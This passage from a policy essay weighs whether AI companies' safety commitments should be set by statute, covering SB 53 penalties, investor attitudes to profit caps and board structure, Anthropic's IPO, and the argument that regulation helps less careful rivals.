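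Legislators could fix this by writing the minimum promises themselves. A law could require outside testing and cover dangerous models from the start of training, so that a company couldn't avoid those duties by editing a document. It would also need larger penalties, since SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size. But statutes change slowly, while a company can revise a voluntary framework as soon as it discovers a new danger. OpenAI's framework was 17 months old when Astra tested it, so that advantage was smaller in practice.

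### What tighter control might cost

The main argument against binding companies more tightly is that investors would take their money elsewhere. If OpenAI or Anthropic then fell behind, the most powerful systems would belong to companies with no legal duty to the public. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its filing. According to Mowshowitz, the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it says it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

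Investors have shown that they care about returns, most clearly when they provided funding in 2024 that would have become debt if OpenAI had kept its profit caps. They seem to care much less about votes. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), although the buyers got almost no say in running the company. Anthropic is not a complete exception. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

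A cap on profits probably deters more investment than a separate board does. Investors may accept powerful founders because founders usually want the stock to rise too, but investors might be warier of trustees who had used their power to give up a large profit. Nobody has tested how investors would react to such trustees at a leading AI company. But OpenAI could put different people on the Foundation's board without limiting anyone's returns, so the need to raise capital is a weak reason for leaving the two boards nearly identical.

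The fear of losing to less careful rivals is a weaker argument against a statute than against restricting one company, because a statute also restricts that company's competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said something similar. OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic, in its filing, treats most measures for slowing AI development as ones the whole industry would have to adopt. A California law would still leave some foreign developers unrestricted, and a stricter law would give them a larger advantage.
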